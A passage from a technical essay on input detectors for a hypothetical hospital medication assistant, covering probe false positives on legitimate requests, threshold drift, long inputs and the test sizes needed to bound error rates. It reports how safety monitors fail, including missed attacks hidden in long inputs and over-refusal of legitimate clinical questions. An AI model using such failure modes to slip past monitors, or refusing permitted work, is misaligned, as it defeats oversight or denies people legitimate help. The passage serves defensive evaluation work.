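A detector can learn not to fire on a kind of request only if its negative examples include something similar. If the medication assistant's harmless examples are all routine questions, they may not include a pharmacist asking, "The chart says 50 mg. Should that be 5?" The pharmacist is trying to prevent a tenfold overdose, but the question resembles the dangerous examples more than the routine ones, so the detector may fire.

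In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured this effect in five language models. For each model, Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means probe to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, then set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests scored above it. The main test used 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in similar wording. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

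The probes caught at least 66 of the 70 harmful requests but also blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 legitimate ones. With the same thresholds, they blocked at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and their AUROC on a broad test was at least 0.996. A developer who relied on those two results would have expected almost no false firings.

The XSTest figures are far lower than the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. The probes differed in where they read the activations, how they combined tokens and how their thresholds were set, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Passing XSTest is weak evidence of how a probe will respond to professionals who routinely discuss dangerous subjects.

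Schwarz also fitted other kinds of classifier to the same 200 examples. These classifiers blocked at most 21.4% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Even with a new threshold chosen using other pairs from the test set, the original probes' two error rates averaged between 22.9% and 32.9%. No threshold could do well because too many legitimate requests scored higher than harmful requests on other topics.

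Classifiers can learn the distinction, however. When Schwarz trained them on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average error fell to between 3.6% and 11.4% for the three models. Language models wrote all these pairs, and real requests may be harder to sort. But the improvement suggests that the missing negatives are a main cause of the false alarms. A hospital could supply them by having its pharmacists write legitimate counterparts to each of the 40 dangerous requests.

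Including hard negatives in training doesn't entirely remove the problem. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes with hard negatives such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The probe they selected for further experiments still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.71% of short hard negatives, and 11.48% of longer harmless conversations that resembled attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the prompts itself, the rates were 0.3%, 14.09%, and 19.67%.

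Some of this reflects their priorities. They set the threshold without hard negatives, and their overall error score weights the false positive rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives. That may suit a general chatbot, where few people ask about exploits. In a hospital, where questions about large opioid doses are routine, the same weighting would hide the errors that matter most.

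Sometimes a request is harmless because of a fact missing from its text, such as a patient's existing tolerance to high doses of opioids. If the detector receives only the question and not the patient's chart, no amount of training can teach it to distinguish this request from a dangerous one with the same wording.

A detector may ignore a relevant fact even when the input contains it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that check cases against written rules, such as a requirement to delete personal data within 90 days. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change the detectors' accuracy. They responded to whether the case description generally suggested wrongdoing. A detector like this in the medication assistant might keep refusing a dose after the hospital had raised the limit and put the new one in the prompt.

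### A fixed threshold in a new setting

When the hospital extends the assistant to another department or language, every request may change in the same way. Suppose the change adds a vector s to the pooled activations. The new score is then

r · (h + s) = r · h + r · s

Every score moves by the same amount, r · s, so the detector ranks dangerous requests above harmless ones as well as it did before. Its AUROC within the new department is therefore unchanged. But if r · s is positive, more harmless requests cross the old threshold.

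Suppose a detector's scores on harmless inputs follow a normal distribution and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If all the scores rise by one standard deviation, 9.2% exceed it. With a stricter threshold that only 0.1% exceed at first, the same rise brings the rate to 1.8%, which is 18 times the original. The stricter threshold still produces fewer false firings, but the rate measured before the rise understates the new rate by a larger factor.

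Sadhu and colleagues tested this with a detector designed to need only ten pairs of labelled examples. They fitted its direction and threshold in each of 20 regulatory domains and tried them in the other 19. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of the combinations. A developer who tried only one or two new domains could easily miss these high rates.

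Similar failures occur in other designs. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested two probes with a threshold set for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts. On XSTest's safe prompts, their false alarm rates were 27% and 31%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies monitors for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. One threshold was meant to keep the false alarm rate under 10%, and the rate estimated from the calibration data was below 8.92% with 95% confidence, but in the test the monitor fired on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.67%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

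Guardrails that don't use activations have this problem too. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests one that compares texts for similarity. During calibration, it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. With new request templates and document formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Raising its threshold had also reduced the number of real problems it caught in the first model's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

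There is less evidence about languages. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused few questions, and most of those it refused were in Swahili or Zulu. An upward drift in some internal score would produce this pattern, but so would other differences in how the model handles these languages.

### Long inputs

Some detectors compute a score at every token and fire if any score passes the threshold. Each token is then another chance to fire. If the false rate per token is p and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false firing in n harmless tokens is

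P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds very low, and for a question of 30 tokens it gives P = 0.03%. But if the medication assistant also reads 50,000 tokens of a patient's chart,

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

To bring this down to 1%, the developers would need a rate of about 1 in 5 million per token.

False firings in real text are not independent, because a phrase that sets off the detector at one token is likely to set it off at the next few. This lowers the chance that a chart has at least one false firing. If false firings always came in runs of ten, the same rate per token would give a chance of about 5% for the 50,000-token chart. The chance would still grow with length, and patients with the longest charts, who are often the sickest, would get the most false refusals.

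Kramár and colleagues found that this depends strongly on how a probe combines tokens. They made long harmless inputs, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by attaching whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. They also hid malicious requests in long inputs of the same kind. They trained all but one of these probes on short inputs only.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
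|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest single token, for each of 20 learned scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

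Averaging token scores almost eliminates false firings on long inputs, but only because the probe hardly fires at all. Hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the score of a short attack. Using the highest token score instead makes the probe fire too often. Under the independence formula, a false rate of about 1 in 500,000 per token would flag 82% of inputs of this length. Taking the highest average over a ten-token window worked much better for both false firings and missed attacks, since one odd token can't raise the score as much. Training on long inputs also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

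Tests on short questions would have shown little of this. The probes in the table flagged between 0.3% and 1.12% of short harmless inputs. On those inputs, the probe that later flagged 82.14% of long inputs was only slightly worse than the plain average.

### Adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs

The usual remedy is to add another detector that recognises out-of-distribution inputs, so that the system can treat the first detector's score with suspicion. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) gives a typical design. It averages a model's activations over an input to get a vector f(x), and measures how far this lies from the average of the safe training examples and from the average of the unsafe ones:

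d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is one of the two averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training examples vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. This quantity, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the training examples vary little. The system flags the input as unfamiliar if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold.

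A density score instead measures how probable an input is under a distribution fitted to the training examples. If that is a single normal distribution, the two approaches are equivalent, because the logarithm of the density is a constant minus d²/2. More flexible density models can fit irregularly shaped groups of examples.

Σ is hard to estimate from few examples because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. An estimate from 40 dangerous requests alone has no inverse, since 40 points vary around their average in at most 39 directions. The hospital can use its thousands of harmless requests to estimate Σ, but the average of the dangerous requests must still be estimated from only 40.

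Averaging over tokens can also hide unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a constructed example in which familiar and unfamiliar sequences have the same average, so the distance cannot separate them even though their tokens differ. In a long chart, one strange paragraph would barely change the average.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many methods treat an input as unfamiliar when a classifier is uncertain about it or when its features lie far from those of the training examples, but neither property is the same as being out-of-distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a borderline dose on an adult ward, and confident about an unfamiliar one, such as a neonatal request. Similarly, a familiar question in unusual wording may lie far from the examples, while a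 question about a newborn may lie close to them because it differs by only one word. Li and colleagues argue that these errors are built into the methods, and that larger models, more data or training on sample outliers do not remove them. They also find that density models have fundamental limits.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect predictor of false firings. The detector may handle some unfamiliar requests correctly. The legitimate requests that Schwarz's probes blocked shared topics and phrasing with harmful ones, so a distance score might well have rated them as familiar. The extra detector's threshold can also drift in a new setting.

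Aviation engineers still have good reason to want such a check. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report on a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. Their example is a neural network that detects other aircraft visually. They call checking that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". An error rate measured on test images supports a claim about new images only if both come from the same distribution, so they include out-of-distribution detection in the safety assessment, along with monitoring during operation and estimates of the network's uncertainty.

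On this account, the right distribution is the one developers identified from the system's requirements. This is useful for the medication assistant because many of its requirements concern facts that ordinary software can check. If the developers tested the detector only on English requests of up to 500 tokens from adult wards, the system can look up the ward and the patient's age, count the tokens and identify the language. These checks flag requests from the neonatal unit on its first day without using a learned distance. They can't detect a new drug or a new way of phrasing orders unless someone thought to list it.

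### What the impossibility results leave open

No learning method can, in general, produce a detector that covers whatever the list leaves out. Work from 2022 showed this, and Fang (2024) extends it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Roughly, detection is "learnable" if a single procedure, given enough training examples, comes close to the lowest achievable error with high probability. It must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Fang proves that no such procedure exists in several broad settings.

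Suppose two hospitals have identical adult wards and give their developers identical training examples. One then opens a neonatal unit and the other a burns unit. Any procedure that learns only from the adult examples must produce the same detector for both hospitals, although the best boundary for one may be poor for the other. Flagging everything that differs from the examples would not solve this, because new requests from the adult wards also differ from any finite set of examples.

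Detection is harder when some unfamiliar inputs are identical to familiar ones. Suppose 5% of requests come from the neonatal unit, and a fifth of those have the same wording as common adult requests. A detector that sees only the words must either let these through, which is an error on 1% of all requests, or also flag the matching adult requests, which are more numerous. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when the two distributions overlap like this. It also shows that detection can be unlearnable even when they don't overlap.

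These theorems concern what a method can guarantee across a whole class of situations, and don't imply that every detector fails in every hospital. Fang points out that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings. A detector can succeed when something restricts what the unfamiliar inputs can look like.

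*A Closer Look* also relaxes the definition by letting the number of examples needed depend on the case (non-uniform learnability), instead of requiring one number to be enough for every case (uniform learnability). Several problems that can't be learned under the stricter definition can be learned under the weaker one, and the paper gives algorithms for them. This is of limited help to a developer, who still can't tell from a guarantee that some number of examples will be enough whether 40 is.

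The most practical way around the theorems is to collect examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Once the hospital has neonatal requests, recognising them is an ordinary classification problem, and the developers can also use them to improve the original detector. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting significantly improved their probes. *AP-OOD* describes a method that works without any unfamiliar examples and can use them as they become available. Both approaches depend on somebody noticing the new kind of request.

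## Setting the threshold and counting the test cases

The medication assistant's developers have to decide how high a request's score must be before the assistant refuses. They then need enough test cases to measure how often the finished trigger is wrong.

### What each catch costs

Raising the threshold makes the trigger refuse fewer requests of every kind, which reduces false firings but increases misses. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables*, an article about diagnostic tests, recommends high sensitivity when the disease is dangerous or fast-growing and a low false positive rate when the treatment is risky. Both considerations apply to the medication assistant.

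If the developers can compare the two harms, they can calculate where to refuse. Suppose a miss does C times as much harm as a false refusal, and a request has probability q of being dangerous. Refusing it prevents an average harm of qC and causes an average harm of 1 − q, so the assistant should refuse when

q > 1/(1 + C)

If C is 1,000, the system should refuse any request whose probability of being dangerous, q, is more than about 0.1%. But the detector's score is a poor estimate of q. If the detector is a logistic regression fitted to 40 dangerous and 4,000 harmless requests, its scores reflect a training set in which 1 request in 101 is dangerous, and the share on the wards may be a hundred times lower.

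Suppose a hospital group sends the assistant 100,000 questions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 10 dangerous questions and 99,990 harmless ones. With a sensitivity of 95%, the trigger stops an average of 9.5 dangerous questions a day.

| False positive rate | False firings per day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 8.7% |
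| 0.01% | about 10 | 49% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the assistant wrongly refuses about 105 questions for every dangerous one it stops. Even at 0.01%, about half of its refusals are wrong. The 1% rate is still worthwhile if a missed dangerous question does more than 105 times as much harm as a false refusal, and if staff keep taking refusals seriously when more than 99% of them are wrong.

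The table overstates how many dangerous requests a real detector would catch, because it keeps sensitivity at 95% in every row. A real detector catches fewer of them as the threshold rises. With the 43% sensitivity of McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, the first row would show 4.3 catches a day and the same 1,000 false firings.

A test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases hides this problem. On such a set, a trigger with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate is right 99% of the times it fires, compared with 0.9% in the hospital group. Tyagi and Heimersheim used balanced test sets, which was reasonable because AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of dangerous cases.

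### Why the threshold needs its own data

If the developers choose the threshold on the final test requests, they will tend to pick one that happens to suit those requests, and the measured error rates will be lower than the true ones.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this effect on a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression (*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, 2024). They treated 44,503 people from 100 earlier studies as a complete population and drew simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people from it, 1,000 of each size. In each, they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears), then compared the measured accuracy with the accuracy in the whole population.

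Choosing the cutoff and measuring accuracy on the same people overstated sensitivity, especially in smaller studies. Levis and colleagues also describe an earlier study of the same kind, on a questionnaire for postnatal depression. On average, sensitivity was 7 percentage points too high in samples of 100 people and 1 point too high in samples of 1,000. The cutoff selected as best ranged from 5 to 17 across the samples of 100.

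About 10% of the people in the depression data had major depression, so a simulated study of 100 people contained roughly ten cases. The medication assistant's developers would have the same number if they held back ten of their 40 dangerous requests and used those ten both to choose the threshold and to test it.

Developers can set the threshold using only harmless requests, by choosing a false positive rate and finding the score that only that share of harmless requests exceeds. This leaves the held-back dangerous requests for measuring sensitivity.

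### Tests without an error

Suppose the trigger's true false positive rate is p. The chance that it stays silent on all of n independent harmless requests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the developers see no false firings, they can rule out any p that would make such a clean result very unlikely. The usual standard is a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

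because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of about 3,000 harmless requests bounds the false positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The hospital group would need the second figure to support the last row of the table.

The same calculation applies to sensitivity. If the trigger catches all n dangerous requests in a test, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/n).

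| Dangerous requests, all caught | Sensitivity shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The hospital's 40 dangerous requests are too few to demonstrate a sensitivity of 95%, even if the developers used all of them for testing and left none for training. *Aletheia*'s screen made no errors on its test questions, correctly refusing nine and passing twelve, but this shows only that its sensitivity is above 72% and its false positive rate is below 22%.

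### Tests with some errors

Each error the trigger makes during testing increases the number of test cases needed. To bound the false positive rate below 0.1%, the developers need about 4,700 harmless requests if one sets off the trigger, and about 6,300 if two do. To show 95% sensitivity, they need 59 dangerous requests if the trigger catches them all, and 93 if it misses one.

These figures come from the exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the highest error rate at which a result this good or better would still have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the lowest rate at which a result this bad or worse would have that probability. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives both ends as quantiles of the beta distribution:

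lower end = Beta⁻¹(α/2; x, n − x + 1)

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x)

Here x is the number of events among n cases, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the trigger catches nine of ten dangerous requests, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 55% to 99.7%. The rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side because the concern is only that the false positive rate may be too high.

Many researchers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

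x/n ± 1.96 √((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n)

This fails badly in small tests. If the trigger gets every case right, x/n is 1, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, "95%" intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

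Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They prefer either the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After five catches out of five, the Bayesian method gives a 95% probability that sensitivity is above 61%, compared with the exact method's bound of 55%. For a safety case, the exact interval's extra width is a minor drawback, and neither figure is high enough to justify letting the trigger act.

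*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies exact intervals to rare harmful outputs and points out two drawbacks. When no harmful output appears in the sample, the lower end is zero, so the interval cannot show that any problem exists. The ends also jump as the sample grows. For a trigger with 3,000 clean results, one false firing on the next request raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Developers who watch the bound as results arrive may be tempted to stop just before such a jump, so they should fix the number of cases before the test begins.

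### Cases that resemble each other

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is correct only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 3,000 harmless requests came from 30 nurses who wrote 100 each. If one nurse's habitual phrasing sets off the detector, it will probably do so many times, and if it doesn't, the other 99 requests add little information. Survey statisticians often estimate the effective number of cases as

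n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of requests per nurse and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same nurse. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 requests are worth about 275, and a clean run bounds the false positive rate at roughly 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Unfortunately a test without errors gives no way to estimate ρ.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated this situation with groups of questions about the same passage of text. When the tests were small, intervals with a standard correction for grouped data still contained the true value too rarely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work on software testing in which small departures from independence also changed the conclusions considerably.

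Synthetic test cases are especially prone to this. If a language model writes 59 dangerous requests as variations on five incident reports and the trigger catches them all, the cautious count is five out of five, which supports a sensitivity of at least 55%.

### Test sets that developers use twice

After a failed test, developers usually go back to improve the detector. They know which cases failed, so their changes are partly a response to those cases. EASA warns in its concept paper that such an iteration may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new, independent one.

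Repeated attempts cause trouble even if nobody looks at the individual failures. A trigger with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% has a 4.85% chance of catching 59 out of 59. If the developers try 20 such versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰ ≈ 63%

Versions of the same detector tend to make the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%. The developers can correct for this by deciding on 20 attempts in advance and allowing each one a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. Each version must then catch 117 out of 117. This correction does not cover changes the developers make after studying the failures.

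### What the sample represents

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. So even 30,000 results from adult wards without a false positive place no bound on the false positive rate in the neonatal unit.

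Including a few neonatal requests in the sample bounds the neonatal false positive rate only loosely. If 2% of 3,000 harmless requests are neonatal, that is 60 requests. A run with no false positives then bounds the overall rate at 0.1%, but the neonatal rate only at about 5%. Claiming a 0.1% bound separately for each of ten departments takes about 3,000 harmless requests from each one. The same applies to hard negatives, which may be rare across the hospital but routine in palliative care.

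### Guarantees from training data

Learning theory offers a way to limit a detector's error without a separate test. EASA asks developers to state how far the error in operation may exceed the error in training, and its concept paper gives a bound that builds on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of points that detectors of this type can label in every possible way. For a flat boundary on 4,096 activations, d is 4,097.

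With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 0.16, so the bound allows a detector that classified them all correctly to be wrong on about 16% of new cases. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 500 million examples. With 40 examples, the bound gives no guarantee because N is far smaller than d.

A test set does much better. For a finished detector and n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

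gap < √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 cases and the same δ, this is about 0.012. The VC bound has to hold for every boundary that training might have selected, including those that fit the examples by luck. The test bound only has to hold for the one boundary the developers fixed before seeing the test cases, so it doesn't depend on the number of activations. If the test produces no errors, the exact binomial method gives a tighter bound on the error rate, 0.03%.

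EASA reaches a similar conclusion about large models such as neural networks. It says that bounds from training data are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of data, and that bounds from testing avoid this problem but require a large additional test set.

A bound on the overall error rate is still of little use for judging how often the trigger misses dangerous requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a representative sample of 10,000 contains only one dangerous request on average. The developers therefore have to collect dangerous requests separately and report sensitivity and the false positive rate as separate figures.

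### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set a threshold for any detector with a guaranteed limit on the probability of missing a dangerous request. Suppose the developers hold back 19 dangerous requests from fitting and set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring one only just sets off the trigger. If every ordering of those 19 scores and the score of the next dangerous request is equally likely, the new request has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest, so the trigger misses it with a probability of at most 5%.

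With n held-back requests and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1). The same method can limit false firings by using the highest scores among harmless requests. Limiting false firings to 0.01% requires at least 9,999 harmless requests.

Nineteen requests for 95% sensitivity sounds like a bargain compared with 59, but the two guarantees differ. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 that the developers might have drawn. The hospital gets a trigger based on one particular set, and the chance that its sensitivity is below 95% is

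0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38%

To reduce that chance to 5%, the developers need 59 held-back requests, the same number as in an ordinary test. The guarantee also covers only misses. If one of the 19 requests scores unusually low, it lowers the threshold, and the trigger may refuse a large share of harmless requests.

The method assumes that the held-back and future requests are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any sequence of scores. Independent draws from an unchanging source satisfy this assumption. A new department, an update to the language model, or doctors learning to reword their questions after a refusal all break it. When calibration and test data differ, the error can be large. A monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gave nearly twice as many false alarms as its limit allowed.

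### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need error rates far below those discussed so far. For civil airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, calculated what it would take to demonstrate such a rate. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs per hour, the chance that it fails within t hours is

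1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A system might be required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it receives ten inputs per second, its probability of failure per input, p, can be no higher than about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

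Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from real programs and found that, for one program, the last fault that had to be removed would take an expected 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program received a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two probes trained on the same 40 requests and reading the same activations would probably share even more of their errors, so developers cannot multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both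 probes miss.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate falls to 1.32 years. The medication assistant is closer to this case than a flight control system is. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could score 30,000 harmless requests in under an hour. But someone has to decide the right response to each request, which would take a pharmacist 500 hours at one minute per request. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheap computing allows much longer simulated tests, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the standard for judging answers can be trusted.

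In 1993 the two had approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which begin with a probability for each possible failure rate and update it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they found that the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion. Prior knowledge can reduce the observation time needed, but it has to be very strong. In one example, an observer who wants a median of a million hours to failure and can test for only 1,000 must already believe before testing that the median is roughly a million.

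The highest reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. Some later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the pair reject this reading in the 2011 article.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use prior knowledge without inventing a complete probability distribution. They state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal". The method then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

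Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a strict goal ε. After n trials without failure, the lowest justifiable confidence that the rate is no higher than a looser bound p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

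In their example, the looser bound was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal was a hundred times stricter. The classical rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car meets the looser bound. The conservative Bayesian method requires only 69 million with 90% prior confidence in the goal, but 476 million with 10% prior confidence. Classical 95% confidence means that a car worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas Bayesian 95% confidence means that this car has a 95% probability of meeting the bound.

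Suppose the medication assistant's developers aimed for a false positive rate of 0.01% and want to show that the rate is below 0.1%. They need about 830 clean results if they are 90% confident that they met the goal, and about 5,700 if they are only 10% confident. No amount of clean testing would support a bound stricter than 0.01%, because they have stated no belief that the rate is lower than that.

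The argument then depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest the justification could come from simple safety mechanisms that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A detector fitted to 40 examples has no comparable support. Its good results on training data are weak evidence, so its developers would struggle to defend a high θ.

A convenient prior can also make the test look much more conclusive than it is. Salako and Muhammad compared a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, with the least favourable prior that matches it on three broad ranges of failure rate. Reaching a 99% probability that the next 46 demands would all succeed took 4,602 demands without failure under the uniform prior and 46,861 under the least favourable one. They still consider extremely high reliability often infeasible to demonstrate.

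Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Under the uniform prior, one failure then raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

The kind of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can make the same two errors as a trigger. In one version of their analysis, the assessors assume only that the total failure rate cannot be zero, so a good monitor might never make one of the two errors. If that error then happens once, the least favourable prior rules out a good monitor, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. If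 the assessors can defend a minimum rate for each error, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵, a finite number of later successes can restore it.

When the log recorded only that the monitor had failed, not the type of error, the same assessors could regain their confidence after a finite number of successes. The less detailed log therefore supported a more favourable conclusion about the same monitor. A hospital that logs its trigger's errors should record whether each was a false firing or a miss.

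## What aviation certification would require

Aviation law doesn't apply to a hospital's medication assistant, but it is a useful model. Aviation engineers first assess how badly each possible failure could hurt people. That assessment determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the developer has to produce.

### Two failures, two severities

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, which the industry standard ARP4761A describes. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard, and grade each failure condition by severity. A trigger's misses and false firings are separate failure conditions and can receive different grades.

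*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) makes such an assessment of ADIMA, a neural-network system that recognises which lamps are plugged into an aircraft's electronics by measuring their voltage at different currents. ADIMA can serve both cabin and emergency lights.

| Failure | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing (cabin lights) | Emergency lights still give enough light | No safety effect |
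| Detects nothing (emergency lights) | Emergency lighting fails entirely | Hazardous |
| Calls a working lamp broken | Early maintenance | Minor |
| Calls a broken lamp working | Lamp stays dark and nobody knows | Major |
| Takes another device for a lamp | Possible fire | Catastrophic |

A single accuracy figure for ADIMA would mix all these errors together, although one costs a maintenance visit and another could start a fire.

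For the medication assistant, a miss could lead to a fatal overdose. Aviation would class that as "hazardous", because it mostly reserves "catastrophic" for failures that kill several people or destroy the aircraft. A false firing is usually minor, because a nurse who gets a needless refusal can phone the pharmacy, but during a cardiac arrest the same refusal could be fatal. An aviation engineer would therefore assess false firings in routine use and in emergencies separately. Acting wrongly can also be worse than failing to act. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function that pushed the nose down on a faulty sensor reading led to two fatal crashes.

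Engineers also look for common causes, which are single faults that defeat several protections at once. For this reason, Luettig and colleagues conclude that emergency lighting built on ADIMA needs redundant parts of dissimilar design. In a hospital group, one update to the language model could shift the detector's scores on every ward at the same time.

### How rare each failure must be

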